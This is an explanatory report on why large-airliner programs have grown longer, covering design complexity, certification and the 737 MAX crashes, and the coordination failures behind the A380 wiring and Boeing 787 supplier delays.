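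Boeing also put many new technologies into the 787 at once. Besides the carbon-fiber structure and new engines, it had electrical systems that replaced ones powered by air from the engines, and a cabin with higher pressure and humidity. Safety rules did not require a more humid cabin, so at least some of the complexity was Boeing's choice. Mallory and colleagues thought manufacturers should instead fix the length of a program at three or four years, use mostly proven technology and accept whatever performance they could achieve in that time. They offered no example of a large airliner developed this way.

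### Why airlines may prefer performance to speed

The two explanations overlap, because a manufacturer may choose a feature that the aircraft would not sell without. New designs have typically burned about 15 percent less fuel than those they replaced, and the ICCT found that market forces produced this improvement even without regulation. An airliner that arrived two years sooner but burned only 5 percent less fuel might not find buyers.

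Suppose a new aircraft burns $10 million of fuel a year, while the one it replaces burns $12.5 million. If the new aircraft arrives a year late, the airline spends an extra $2.5 million on fuel. If it burns 1 percent less than planned, the airline saves $100,000 a year, or $2.5 million over 25 years. An airline that values distant savings less than immediate ones would want an improvement closer to 2 percent, but it could still reasonably wait a year for such a small gain.

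A head start may not be worth much to the manufacturer either. Spitz and colleagues gave an example in which airlines buy 100 aircraft of a certain type each year. A manufacturer that reaches the market a year before its only rival sells 70 in that year instead of 50. The 20 extra aircraft are about 2 percent of the 980 it makes in total. It also loses money on them, because they sell for $55 million each but cost $77 million to build while its workers are still learning. If better performance instead raised its market share from 50 to 55 percent for the following 18 years, it would sell 90 more aircraft, most of them at a profit.

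Spitz and colleagues still considered speed valuable. A company that reaches the market first may win customers who stay with it, and steady orders keep its production costs down. Finishing sooner also reduces interest payments and engineering costs. Their example leaves out these benefits, so it probably understates the value of a head start.

Large airliners have only two major manufacturers, which may reduce the competitive pressure to develop them quickly. Boeing and Airbus built 78 percent of all commercial jets delivered between 1960 and 2024, according to Hameed and Rutherford. Each already sells aircraft that its factories have learned to build cheaply, and a new design would take sales from them. ICCT reports that certifications of new types fell from a peak of six a year in the late 1990s to less than one a year after 2020, and that apart from the 777X the manufacturers have not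 committed to another new type before 2035. This is stronger evidence of little pressure to start new aircraft than of little pressure to finish them quickly. Delays are expensive once a company has launched an aircraft and promised delivery dates.

A manufacturer in a hurry can also build a derivative. The manufacturers told Spitz and colleagues that derivatives took 28 to 40 months from early market analysis to first delivery, compared with six to eight years for new designs. If companies choose derivatives when they need speed, they will mostly start new designs when performance matters more than schedule. The average length of those programs would then be a poor measure of how fast the companies could work.

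### Whether complexity explains the longer programs

The available comparisons don't clearly show that complexity alone explains why development didn't get faster. If it did, programs of similar complexity should take no longer than they used to. The A220 is close to the A320 in size and took about twice as long to develop, but it has a carbon-fiber wing and more software, and its manufacturer was less experienced. The 777X will take about three times as long as the original 777, even though Boeing kept much of the fuselage and had less to design. Engine faults and certification explain that delay better than a threefold increase in complexity would.

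The evidence from car projects covers more cases but is also inconclusive. In the 72 projects from 1980 to 1999 described in MIT Sloan Management Review, the number of physical prototypes per project did not fall significantly. Tougher crash rules may have created a need for more tests, which used up the work that simulation saved. In that case, companies would have built even more prototypes without computers. But managers also said that engineers distrusted the simulations and built prototypes to check them. If that explains the result, simulation saved little work.

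Simulation also has no clear baseline for comparison. *The impact of crash simulation on productivity and problem-solving in automotive R&D*, based on 29 interviews with experts from German car makers and American universities, divides the history of crash simulation into five phases. Each brought a large change either in productivity or in the ability to solve problems. One can at least estimate how long the old method would have taken when simulation speeds up familiar work, but there is no old method for problems that engineers could not solve before.

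The 787 raises the same difficulty. If simulation doubled its engineers' productivity, then by the formula the same aircraft would have taken 180 months, or 15 years, without simulation, which is seven and a half years longer than it took. But Boeing would be very unlikely to have launched a program that it expected to take that long. It would have designed a simpler aircraft with more aluminum, perhaps in about the time the 777 took. Compared with that program, simulation gave airlines a better aircraft but saved no time.

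Rising costs are good evidence that the work grew, but they can't show how much of the growth happened because simulation made it practical. A direct test would require an experienced manufacturer to use current tools to develop an aircraft with the performance and systems of the original 777. Today's safety rules would still affect the result, and airlines would have little reason to buy the aircraft.

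## Certification and the 737 MAX

An airline may not carry passengers in a new airliner until a regulator certifies the design. Much of the evidence for certification still comes from physical tests, so simulation shortens the process only where the regulator accepts a calculation instead. Until the 2010s, certification accounted for only a small part of the growth in development time. Since the two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, however, Boeing's newest aircraft have spent longer between first flight and certification than between launch and first flight.

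### How regulators certify an airliner

Boeing and Airbus make most large airliners, so the FAA in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) do most of the certification. Each generally accepts the other's certificates, though they sometimes disagree about safety. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains the American process to Congress. *Aeroelastic certification with EASA* (Garcia, 2026) describes the European process, in which Garcia works as a structures expert.

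The manufacturer starts by applying for a type certificate. It then agrees with the regulator on the certification basis, the list of requirements the aircraft must meet. These are normally the rules in force on the day of the application. The regulator writes special conditions for any design feature the rules do not cover. Special conditions have become more common as cockpits and flight controls have come to depend on software.

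Next, the manufacturer and the regulator agree on a means of compliance for each requirement, which can be a calculation, an inspection, a laboratory test, a ground test, a flight test or a combination. The manufacturer produces the evidence, and the regulator decides how much of it to check. EASA looks more closely at novel or complex designs and takes the company's record into account. Once the manufacturer has shown that the aircraft meets every requirement, the regulator issues the type certificate. The factory needs a separate production certificate, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate.

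According to Garcia, a large aircraft typically takes five years to go from application to type certificate. The manufacturer may produce about 1,500 documents, of which EASA may review 40 to 70 percent. Each of some 19 technical disciplines may need 20 to 25 meetings lasting several days, or about 400 meetings in total. Most of this happens while engineers are still designing and building the aircraft, so certification does not add five years to the program.

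A delay can also create more certification work. In the United States, an application to certify an airliner is valid for five years. If the program takes longer, the manufacturer may have to meet rules that the FAA adopted after design work began.

The rule for proving structural strength is a good example of how far regulators trust simulation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Proof of structure*, a manufacturer may use structural analysis only for the kind of structure "for which experience has shown this method to be reliable." Otherwise it has to run tests. The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), which guides manufacturers on how to comply, says the rule's basic intent has not changed since the early 1940s. The guidance distinguishes three kinds of structure.

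| Structure | Usual evidence |
|---|---|
| New: significantly different design or materials | Analysis and new strength tests, sometimes of a nearly complete airframe |
| Similar new: comparable design and materials | Analysis checked against earlier tests, and limited new tests |
| Derivative: nearly identical design, materials and stress levels | Analysis supported by earlier tests, possibly with no new ones |

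For complex modern structures, the FAA considers finite element models reliable only once full-scale tests have confirmed them. A heavier version of an existing aircraft, with thicker parts in the same arrangement, might therefore need no new strength test. This means the FAA relies on simulation least for new designs, where it could replace the most testing. A physical test revealed damage in the 787's composite wing joint, which suggests that the FAA is right to be cautious.

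### How long flight testing takes

Spitz and colleagues estimate that flight testing takes 1,800 to 2,000 hours, with each aircraft flying 30 to 50 hours per month. The flying would therefore take between 36 aircraft-months (1,800 ÷ 50) and about 67 (2,000 ÷ 30). They used a figure of about 40. The calendar time depends on how many aircraft share the work.

| Test aircraft | At best | With 40 aircraft-months | At worst |
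|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 13 months | 22 months |
| 4 | 9 months | 10 months | 17 months |
| 5 | 7 months | 8 months | 13 months |

The A350 flew at a similar rate. Airbus flew five aircraft for a total of about 2,600 hours in the 15 and a half months before certification, or about 34 hours per aircraft per month. The true rate was somewhat higher because the five did not all start flying at once.

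Even 50 hours of flying a month is less than two hours a day. Designing and installing the test instruments takes a lot of time, and crews also have to inspect the aircraft, study the data and wait for suitable weather. Boeing's 757 and 767 flew on about the same number of days during testing, but the 757 spent many more days on the ground because of extra support work and documentation. Manufacturers could therefore speed up flight testing by preparing and documenting flights faster, even if they flew just as many hours.

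According to Spitz and colleagues, the number of hours had been growing, partly because FAA requirements had become stricter and aircraft systems more complex.

### Replacing tests with calculations

Certification by analysis means showing that an aircraft meets a requirement by calculation or simulation instead of a physical test. In *Flying digitally* (2022), the journalist Keith Button reported that manufacturers typically needed 12 to 18 months to fly all the maneuvers for certification. Rob Gregg, chief aerodynamicist of Boeing's airliner division, told him that analysis might eventually replace half of the flight-test conditions. If flying time also fell by half, the manufacturer would save six to nine months, which is at most a tenth of a 90-month program. It might also build fewer test aircraft, which would save money but little or no time.

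Simulation could also make testing safer. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet stalled just after takeoff while its crew was collecting certification data with one engine at idle. All four people on board died. US investigators concluded that a simulation could have shown Gulfstream that the aircraft could not take off safely at the target speed.

NASA published a long-term plan for this approach, *A guide for aircraft certification by analysis* (Mauery et al., 2021), which does not bind manufacturers or regulators. The guide calls for better uncertainty quantification, which means calculating how far a simulated result may be from the true one. Regulators need that estimate to judge how likely a design is to meet the rules. Suppose a simulation predicts that a wing will break at 1.56 times the expected load, and the rules require it to withstand 1.5 times that load. If the prediction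 error has a standard deviation of 2 percent, the wing has about a 97 percent chance of passing. If the standard deviation is 4 percent, the chance falls to about 83 percent.

Juan Alonso, a Stanford professor and co-author of the guide, told Button that regulators would not find simulations credible without such calculations. He also suggested that a simulation should establish with at least 99.9999 percent certainty that an aircraft meets a safety threshold. Engineers could not prove this just by comparing simulations with tests. To be 95 percent sure that a method fails less than once in a million cases, they would need about three million comparisons with no failures.

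Alonso's other standard is that a simulation should be as good as a flight test. This is easier to meet because wind and temperature make flight tests inexact too. A reader replied in Aerospace America's *The limits of certification by analysis* that when a simulation combines several complex physical processes, its results are closer to expert opinion.

The weakness of simulation near the stall is a particular problem for certification, which requires precise speeds. Alonso said that the RANS method's prediction of a wing's maximum lift could differ by 10 to 15 percent from that of the more accurate large-eddy simulation. Stall speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the maximum lift coefficient, so if the true coefficient is 10 to 15 percent lower than predicted, the aircraft stalls at a speed 5 to 8 percent higher. The runway distance it needs to accelerate to takeoff speed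 grows roughly with the square of that speed, so this distance would be 11 to 18 percent longer.

Regulators accept analysis mainly for changes to aircraft that they have already certified. *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies have certified large antenna installations this way since the early 2000s. The FAA and EASA accept CFD as evidence that an antenna cover on the fuselage will not cause vibration problems. But Bekemeyer and colleagues, who come from Boeing, Airbus, NASA and the German Aerospace Center (DLR), write that certification still depends fundamentally on physical testing. They have asked other researchers to calculate the air loads on an antenna cover and the strength of its mountings, and to state the uncertainty in their results, which are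 due in January 2027. The exercise is meant to develop methods that engineers could later use for harder cases.

Carbon-fiber structures are one of those harder cases. Herman and Doeland of EASA explain in *Reliability of Composite Analysis* that manufacturers still test them extensively. They propose concentrating first on structures similar to ones that manufacturers have already tested. Flutter is a vibration that can destroy a wing or tail in flight. According to Garcia, manufacturers calculate when it will occur and support the calculation with wind-tunnel, ground and flight tests. The standard calculation uses a simplified model of the airflow because full CFD takes too much computing.

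Guidance on using simulation for certification has been slow. AIAA (2021), the American aerospace engineers' association, recommended six tasks for companies that want to replace flight tests with models. EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020) proposed guidance for structures, but in 2026 Garcia still listed that guidance among future developments, along with AI surrogate models. In June 2026, Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* described certification by analysis as a long-pursued idea that had not yet materialized. Little had changed since 2001, when Spitz and colleagues found that manufacturers could use simulation to help certify some derivative aircraft but typically not new ones.

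### The 737 MAX

A manufacturer can avoid much of the work of certifying a new type by modifying an old one. The FAA first certified the 737 in December 1967 and has since approved about a dozen amended certificates for later versions, without ever requiring Boeing to get a new one. To get an amended certificate, the manufacturer concentrates on what it has changed, and some older features can stay under older rules. Pilots who already fly the aircraft may also need little extra training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training.

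Boeing applied to certify the MAX in early 2012, first flew it in January 2016 and received the amended certificate in early 2017. It delivered the first one on schedule that May. Certification took about five years, as long as EASA typically needs for a large aircraft, so basing the MAX on an existing design seems to have saved more work than time.

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted farther forward. In some maneuvers they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In March 2016, two months after the first flight, Boeing changed the design so that MCAS could also act at low speed and move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the airflow,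 but MCAS used only one.

The FAA had long let manufacturers' employees approve some work on its behalf. Elias reports that the agency's certification service had about 1,350 employees to oversee 1,600 manufacturers, and that the Seattle office, which mainly supervised Boeing, had about 40. Delegation can also save time, and manufacturers told Spitz and colleagues they wanted more of it. In September 2016 the FAA delegated certification of the MAX's flight control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing.

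Boeing assumed that if MCAS lowered the nose by mistake, pilots would recognize the problem within seconds and follow a familiar procedure. It tested this assumption in a flight simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had simulated only the movement of the tail, not a sensor fault that could cause it. Such a fault would also make the control column shake and set off several warnings at once, so the pilots in the simulator had an easier problem to solve than the crews of the two aircraft that crashed.

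On October 29, 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to lower the nose. Each time the pilots raised it, the software reset after five seconds and lowered it again.

The FAA estimated in November that the MAX would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times its acceptable limit. It expected around 15 crashes over the life of the fleet without new software. But it judged that new instructions to pilots would reduce the risk enough until July 2019, so it let airlines keep flying the aircraft. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. The sensor connected to MCAS showed the nose pointing up at about 75 degrees, while the other showed a normal climb.

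Other regulators grounded the MAX first, and the FAA followed on March 13. On March 11, the FAA had expected to require design changes by April, but it did not approve the modified aircraft until November 2020, 20 months after the grounding. Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and to act only once each time they detected a high angle. Pilots had to train in a simulator after all.

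The grounding lasted more than a quarter as long as the MAX's development. Using both sensors from the start would probably have delayed the aircraft by months at most, although it might have led the FAA to look more closely at MCAS and require more training. The risk came from a combination of new software, a single sensor and pilots' reactions, which was easy to miss when engineers assessed each change separately. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators recommended that the FAA evaluate how each change affects the whole aircraft and its crew.

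### The 2020 law and the later versions

In October 2018, a few weeks before the first crash, a new US law directed the FAA to streamline certification and reduce delays, partly by making full use of delegation. Congress repealed those provisions in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The new law required the FAA to supervise delegated work more closely and to update its guidance on cockpit design and pilots' reactions. It also required manufacturers to adopt formal systems for managing safety risks and banned undue pressure on employees who act for the FAA.

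The law also barred the FAA from certifying any airliner after December 2022 without a modern system for alerting the crew to faults, which the 737 lacked. Boeing had not finished certifying the shorter MAX 7 and the longer MAX 10 by then. Congress exempted both on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the whole MAX family, so Boeing did not have to redesign the cockpit.

The MAX 7 first flew in March 2018 and received its amended certificate in the third quarter of 2026, according to Boeing (2026). The MAX 10 first flew in June 2021 and received its amended certificate in October 2026. The wait between first flight and certification was about 100 months for the MAX 7 and 64 for the MAX 10, compared with 13 for the first version, the MAX 8.

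Vasile attributes the MAX 10's delays mainly to supply chain problems, fallout from the crashes and the engines' anti-ice system. Boeing had found that if pilots left the system on in dry air, it could overheat the engine inlet and cause parts to break off. In 2023 Boeing asked the FAA to exempt the MAX 7 while it developed a fix. It withdrew the request in January 2024, after a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight, and had to finish the new design before certification. No new rule caused this delay, though Boeing might have found it easier to get an exemption before the crashes.

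Incomplete paperwork caused delays too. In September 2022 the FAA told Boeing it had accepted only about a tenth of the MAX 7's safety assessments. The following month it said some documents were incomplete and Boeing needed to reconsider others. Four years later, with flight testing of the MAX 10 finished, Boeing's chief executive said the company still had about three documents to deliver, and that the FAA had far more to review for the MAX 10 than for the MAX 7.

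The time a document spends with a regulator can overstate the delay the regulator causes. Suppose the FAA needs six weeks to review each version of a safety assessment. Approval takes six weeks if it accepts the first version. If the manufacturer has to revise the document twice and takes eight weeks each time, approval takes 6 + 8 + 6 + 8 + 6 = 34 weeks. The FAA has the document for 18 of those weeks, but the process would have been 28 weeks shorter if the first version had been complete.

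Rules can add time even when the paperwork is good. Spitz and colleagues reported that European requirements for escape hatches on some earlier 737 derivatives led to extensive redesigns that took several months. EASA also set special conditions for a large fuel tank in the fuselage of the Airbus A321XLR, a long-range derivative of the A320. Airbus had to strengthen and protect the tank, and the aircraft entered service in late 2024 instead of 2023. EASA still certified it 25 months after its first flight, which suggests that a more cautious regulator alone doesn't explain the MAX 10's 64 months. The comparison is imperfect because the US law applies mainly to the FAA and American manufacturers. Neither Boeing nor the FAA has published how much of the MAX 10's delay came from each cause.

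### How car makers get approval

American car makers certify the safety of their own cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets the standards and describes the crash tests it will use, but does not approve cars before they go on sale. It buys some cars from dealers, tests them and can order a recall if they fail. A manufacturer must take reasonable care before certifying a car, and may rely on simulation to make its decision. Each new model does need a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency for its exhaust emissions before sale.

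In the EU, a national authority has to approve a new vehicle model before anyone can sell it, and the approval applies in every member country. A test organization carries out the required tests or watches the manufacturer do so. For certain requirements, manufacturers can submit simulations if they have first checked them against physical tests. Bus makers, for example, can use a simulation to show that a bus will protect its passengers if it rolls over. In 2026 Euro NCAP, which rates cars' safety for buyers, added more simulated crashes to its ratings to cover more body sizes and seating positions. It still crashes real cars and compares the simulations with physical tests.

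Car makers can use simulation results sooner than aircraft manufacturers can, partly because in the United States they don't have to persuade a regulator first. They can also check their models more easily, since they can crash dozens of cars, while an aircraft manufacturer rarely has more than one or two complete airframes to test on the ground. Regulators can also accept more risk with cars, because a fault in one car usually endangers fewer people than a fault in an airliner.

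### Whether certification is the main obstacle

Aerospace America has argued that a new airliner takes an average of ten years from conception to service, several of them spent on FAA certification, and that manufacturers can avoid this delay only by moving much of their testing onto computers. Boeing's recent programs support this view. The 737 MAX 10 spent more than five years between first flight and certification, and Boeing cited certification as a reason for four of the six delays it announced to the 777X.

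Earlier programs give a different impression. The table compares the time from first flight to type certificate with the time from launch to service, using commonly cited dates.

| Aircraft | First flight to certificate | Launch to service | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 707 | 9 months | 36 months | 25% |
| Boeing 747 | 11 months | 45 months | 24% |
| Airbus A320 | 12 months | 49 months | 24% |
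| Boeing 777 | 10 months | 56 months | 18% |
| Airbus A380 | 20 months | 82 months | 24% |
| Boeing 787 | 20 months | 90 months | 22% |
| Airbus A350 | 16 months | 97 months | 16% |

The time from first flight to certificate averaged between 10 and 11 months for the four older aircraft and almost 19 for the three newer ones. This increase accounts for only about eight of the 43 months added to development. The table leaves out certification work before the first flight, which has probably grown too, but it includes time manufacturers spent fixing faults, which they would have had to do even without a regulator.

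Two of the longest delays also had little to do with the type certificate. Boeing planned to first fly the 787 in late summer 2007 but did not do so until December 2009, so the program was more than two years late before certification flights could begin. Regulators certified the A380 in December 2006, but the first passengers did not board until ten months later because Airbus was still struggling to install the wiring in customers' aircraft.

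## Coordination between sites and suppliers on the A380 and 787

Airbus and Boeing built large sections of the A380 and the 787 in several countries and joined them in a final assembly hall. In both programs, some sections arrived unfinished or with parts that did not fit, and the aircraft had to wait while workers fixed these problems. Such problems caused most of the A380's 20-month delay and about half of the 787's 40-month delay. More accurate airflow or stress calculations would not have prevented them.

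### Why the A380's wires were too short

Airbus made the A380's nose and center fuselage in France, the forward and rear fuselage in Germany, the wings in Britain and the tail in Spain, and assembled them in Toulouse. Engineers in Hamburg designed the electrical harnesses for the German sections. A harness is a bundle of wires with connectors, and brackets hold it against the structure.

Christian Streiff, who took over Airbus in the summer of 2006, said in a speech that October that the A380 had 530 kilometers of cable, 100,000 wires and 40,300 connectors (FlightGlobal, 2006). Its wiring was twice as complex as that of the A340-600, the next largest Airbus.

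Harness designers relied on the digital mock-up to find a route through the structure, measure it and order wires of the right length. This works only if the mock-up contains the latest version of everything along the route. Streiff said incompatible design tools were the root cause of the trouble.

Shelley's *What can go wrong when you give IT the large* repeats the usual account, in which the German and Spanish offices used version 4 of the design program CATIA while the French and British offices used version 5. As a result, engineers in Hamburg could not add their wiring changes to the common mock-up in France. Version 5 was largely a new program, and converting a model from version 4 could preserve a part's shape but lose the rules that had produced it, which made the part harder to revise.

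The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006) adds that Noël Forgeard, Airbus's chief executive during the design work, had asked every site to use one system, and that the German engineers resisted. CATIA had offered three-dimensional design since 1986, and version 4 added more advanced mock-up tools in 1994, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Testing Reality in an Increasingly Complex Design Space*, so the newspaper is wrong to describe version 4 as two-dimensional. Streiff also listed version 4 among the proven tools that Airbus was about to install at the A380 sites. The age of the German software was therefore probably not the main problem. In a statement that appears in domain-b's *Airbus confirms further A380 delay and launches company restructuring plan* (2006), Airbus blamed the late introduction of the three-dimensional mock-up and the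 inexperience of the people using it.

According to the French senator Le Grand (2006), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires économiques*, flight tests led to frequent changes in the aircraft, and the engineers in Hamburg could not update their harness designs fast enough. Unlike their French colleagues, they had not gained experience with this kind of work on the A340-600. The mismatches became obvious when workers in Toulouse joined the sections.

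Suppose a designer measures a route and orders a wire 30 meters long. A week later, another site moves a bracket, and the route becomes 30.4 meters. Unless the change reaches the mock-up in time for the designer to order a longer wire, the factory will build the harness to the old drawing, and it will be too short to reach the connector.

### What the digital mock-up missed

A digital mock-up can reveal a conflict between two parts only if it describes both correctly. Tom Williams, who ran Airbus's aircraft programs, told AIN (*Airbus gets to grips with wire woes*, 2006) that engineers had found brackets that did not fit where the computer predicted, and walls where it showed open space. He told The Seattle Times that German engineers had entered their work in ways that distorted the results. The system held 500,000 models, so few people could have noticed such errors by looking.

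Some errors would have remained even if every site had used the same software. Airbus had used a lot of aluminum wire, which is lighter than copper for the same current. According to Williams, bends shorten aluminum wires more than copper ones, and the models did not allow for this properly. A cable running the length of the aircraft could end up half a meter too short, an error of only 1 percent over 50 meters but enough to make the cable unusable.

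The aircraft also had little room for corrections. Le Grand reports that Airbus had reduced the space for the harnesses to make passengers more comfortable. The ceiling of the main deck was also the floor of the upper deck, and it carried cables for both decks.

### Late changes and customized cabins

Andreas Fehring, who managed the A380's move into production, told the journalist Kingsley-Jones in July 2006 that Airbus had faced far more changes than expected. The changes came from laboratory tests, flight tests and airlines' requests. For example, if a flight test showed that a power cable ran too close to a signal line, engineers had to separate them to prevent interference, which could mean moving a bracket and ordering a longer harness.

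Each airline also wanted its own cabin, typically with around 500 seat-back screens. DW cited reports that the wiring problems mainly concerned in-flight entertainment. Airbus had tried to prevent late changes by making airlines choose their cabin specifications very early. According to Fehring, this partly backfired because some airlines had not thought their choices through and later asked to change them.

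Airbus was testing the aircraft, adapting it for customers and increasing production at the same time. Fehring gave the example of a change that takes 100 hours per aircraft. Airbus had already assembled ten other airframes to save time, so it had to make the change on those as well as on the three test aircraft, which took 1,300 hours in total. If it had built only the test aircraft by then, the change would have taken 300 hours.

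In 2005 Airbus chose to send incomplete sections to Toulouse rather than hold them back and slow production. Teams from the other factories then had to travel to Toulouse to finish them. An electrical check that should have kept each aircraft at one station for about two weeks took several months.

### Repairs, delays and cost

Workers could correct a simple fault with a kit of extra wires. If a harness had become too short, they had to replace the whole harness, because each new connection would have added electrical resistance. Many wires ran behind air-conditioning ducts and other equipment. Workers also had to enter every change in the production records and the design model. By December 2006, nearly 3,000 visiting employees were working in Toulouse, including more than 1,000 engineers from Hamburg.

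Streiff considered stopping the production line. The head of sales, John Leahy, argued that restarting it might take two years and that many of the 166 orders would be gone by then. Airbus kept the line open. Workers wired the first 25 aircraft largely by hand, while engineers installed common tools and redesigned the harnesses for the 26th aircraft onward. AviationPros' *A380's Wiring Fix for Just One Plane, Not Whole Fleet* (2007) reported that by late January Airbus had finished wiring the first aircraft for Singapore Airlines but was still working on the common design system.

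Airbus announced three major delays and a smaller one.

| Date | Change to deliveries | Stated effect on operating profit |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | Two to six months later | None given |
| June 2006 | Six to seven months later again, with nine aircraft in 2007 | About €500 million less each year from 2007 to 2010 |
| October 2006 | More than a year later again on average, with one aircraft in 2007 | €4.8 billion less in total from 2006 to 2010 |
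| May 2008 | 12 aircraft instead of 13 in 2008, and 21 instead of 25 in 2009 | Not yet calculated |

*Airbus A380 Six Months Behind Schedule* (DW, 2005) reports the first announcement. The June 2006 figures come from *Airbus announces shift in A380 production schedule* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2006) and *Revised Airbus A380 delivery schedule* (2006), which was published by Airbus's parent company, EADS. The €4.8 billion includes the €2 billion that EADS had already announced, according to *Airbus superjumbo disaster to cost £3bn and thousands of jobs* (Harrison, 2006). Louis Gallois, who replaced Streiff in October 2006, told French members of parliament that the delays would also reduce cash flow by €6.3 billion over the same period (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 12*, 2006).

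These amounts measure the difference from the original plan and are larger than the cost of the repairs. They include compensation to airlines and profits that Airbus would earn later than planned. Gallois expected to recover part of the loss after 2010.

Airbus (2008) attributed the last delay to the hand-wired aircraft, which needed more time and people than expected and held up the change to the new production process. Many airlines therefore waited much longer than the first one. According to Le Grand, Airbus originally planned to deliver 109 aircraft by the end of 2009. In October 2006 it reduced this to 39, and it delivered 23, although by then a recession had also made some airlines less eager to receive theirs.

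### Why managers learned late

People in the factories noticed the problem long before Airbus announced its full extent. The Seattle Times dates the first clear signs to soon after production began in mid-2004, and AIN reports that Airbus identified the bottlenecks in spring 2005. Wiring problems delayed the first flights of some test aircraft by months that year. Airbus announced the two longest delays in June and October 2006.

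In *La situation d'EADS et ses perspectives d'évolution* (2007), senators Le Grand and Ries report that Forgeard blamed the engineers in Hamburg for not checking that their drawings stayed compatible with the overall design. He told them that the fault had come to light much later, in Toulouse, and admitted that managers had trusted the remedies too much and misjudged how serious the problem was.

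Delivery dates gave a misleading picture of progress. When a newspaper blamed Hamburg for the first delay, a spokesman for Airbus's German company replied, "What we have delivered, we delivered on time" (DW, *Airbus' German Wing Denies Parts Delay*, 2005). This could have been true even if the sections were unfinished, because Airbus was sending incomplete sections to Toulouse to avoid slowing the line.

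Spare time in the schedule can also hide delays. If a program has 20 weeks of slack and falls another week behind every week, the delivery date stays the same for 20 weeks, and a manager who looks only at that date sees nothing wrong. Fehring said that Airbus had used up all its contingency time in this way.

EADS gave a similar explanation when the French stock market regulator accused it and several executives of misusing inside information. According to FlightGlobal, the company said that it had tried to correct the electrical problems from October 2005 to April 2006 and had believed in good faith that its measures would work. A status report in May showed that they had failed. EADS was defending itself, but the regulator's sanctions committee cleared everyone in 2009. Reviewing the decision in *Chronique droit financier et boursier*, de Vauplane, Daigre, de Saint Mars and colleagues (2010)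 note that the delay known in March 2006 affected only one aircraft in 27, which the committee considered a normal difficulty at that stage.

Others suspected concealment. Streiff complained of a "green culture" in which the truth did not come out, presumably a reference to progress reports that marked everything green. A French union leader accused the Germans of hiding the problem to protect jobs. Arnaud Lagardère, whose company was one of EADS's main shareholders, said that Forgeard had been too busy trying to become head of EADS. All of them had reasons to blame someone else, and the evidence fits a serious misjudgment better than a plan to deceive. Such misjudgments are more likely, though, when employees hesitate to report bad news.

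Gallois thought the deeper cause was that Airbus had merged four national companies legally but not industrially, so each still had its own methods and informal chain of command. Le Grand and Ries doubted that this explained everything, because they saw no similar trouble in EADS's other programs. But Airbus had already had a smaller problem with the A340-600. Moxon reported that the first deliveries would be three months late after a mix-up over design standards at the British wing factory, where suppliers had struggled since Airbus introduced a new three-dimensional design system.

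### How Boeing divided up the 787

Airbus had made most of the A380's structure in its own factories. Boeing outsourced much more of the work on the 787. On earlier airliners, it had usually designed the main structure itself and given suppliers drawings to follow. On the 787, it asked roughly 50 main partners to design their parts as well as build them, share the development cost and manage their own suppliers. Japanese companies made the wings and part of the fuselage, Alenia of Italy and Vought of Texas made other fuselage sections, and Spirit AeroSystems made the nose. The partners were supposed to install the wiring and other systems before shipping, so that Boeing could eventually assemble an aircraft in three days.

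According to Tang and Zimmerman's *Managing New Product Development and Supply Chain Risks* (2009), Boeing hoped this plan would cut development time from six years to four and development cost from $10 billion to $6 billion. The company outsourced about 70 percent of the 787, compared with 35 to 50 percent of the 737.

Boeing engineer L. J. Hart-Smith had warned against this kind of outsourcing in *Out-Sourced Profits*, a paper he presented at a company symposium in 2001. He argued that a manufacturer cannot avoid the cost of making parts fit together by outsourcing them. It has to plan the joints more carefully than if it did all the work itself, and send its own people to help suppliers with engineering and quality. Otherwise it can perform no better than its weakest supplier. He also pointed out that suppliers who do most of the work can take most of the profit.

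Boeing had expected to join about 1,200 pieces in final assembly, but by a widely repeated account the first 787 arrived in about 30,000 pieces. Tang and Zimmerman write that some partners did not know how to develop whole sections or manage their own suppliers. These partners sent structures without much of their wiring and equipment, and with incomplete records of what remained to be done, so Boeing's mechanics had to find out what was missing before they could finish the work.

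Fasteners were scarce too. Carbon fiber makes aluminum corrode where the two touch, so the 787 needed large numbers of special titanium fasteners. The few companies that made them had reduced their capacity when aircraft orders fell after 2001, so Boeing held parts of the first aircraft together with temporary fasteners.

Boeing presented the first 787 to the public on July 8, 2007 (7/8/07). The aircraft looked finished but lacked most of its systems. Mechanics then had to open up the structure, replace temporary fasteners and install the missing systems. Boeing planned to fly the aircraft within about two months but postponed the flight that September.

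Unlike Airbus, Boeing had required its partners to use the same version of CATIA and a common set of design data, but mechanics still found a gap of about 0.3 inches when they brought the nose and the next fuselage section together in 2007. The more serious problem was that Boeing did not know how far its partners had got. Partners were supposed to report their progress in a shared online system, but Tang and Zimmerman found that some entered information late or inaccurately. Vought did not tell Boeing that it had hired another company to help integrate its sections.

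The contracts may have made this worse. Boeing would not repay the partners' development costs until the aircraft was certified and deliveries had begun. A partner that spent extra to finish early would gain nothing if another finished late, and one that admitted it was late might be blamed for a delay that another partner would have caused anyway.

### How many months the 787 lost

Boeing's announcements give a rough way to separate the coordination problems from the faults found in tests.

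| Date | New target for first delivery | Months added | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | Late November or December 2008 | About 7 | Unfinished sections and fastener shortage |
| January 2008 | Early 2009 | About 2 | Slow progress on suppliers' unfinished work |
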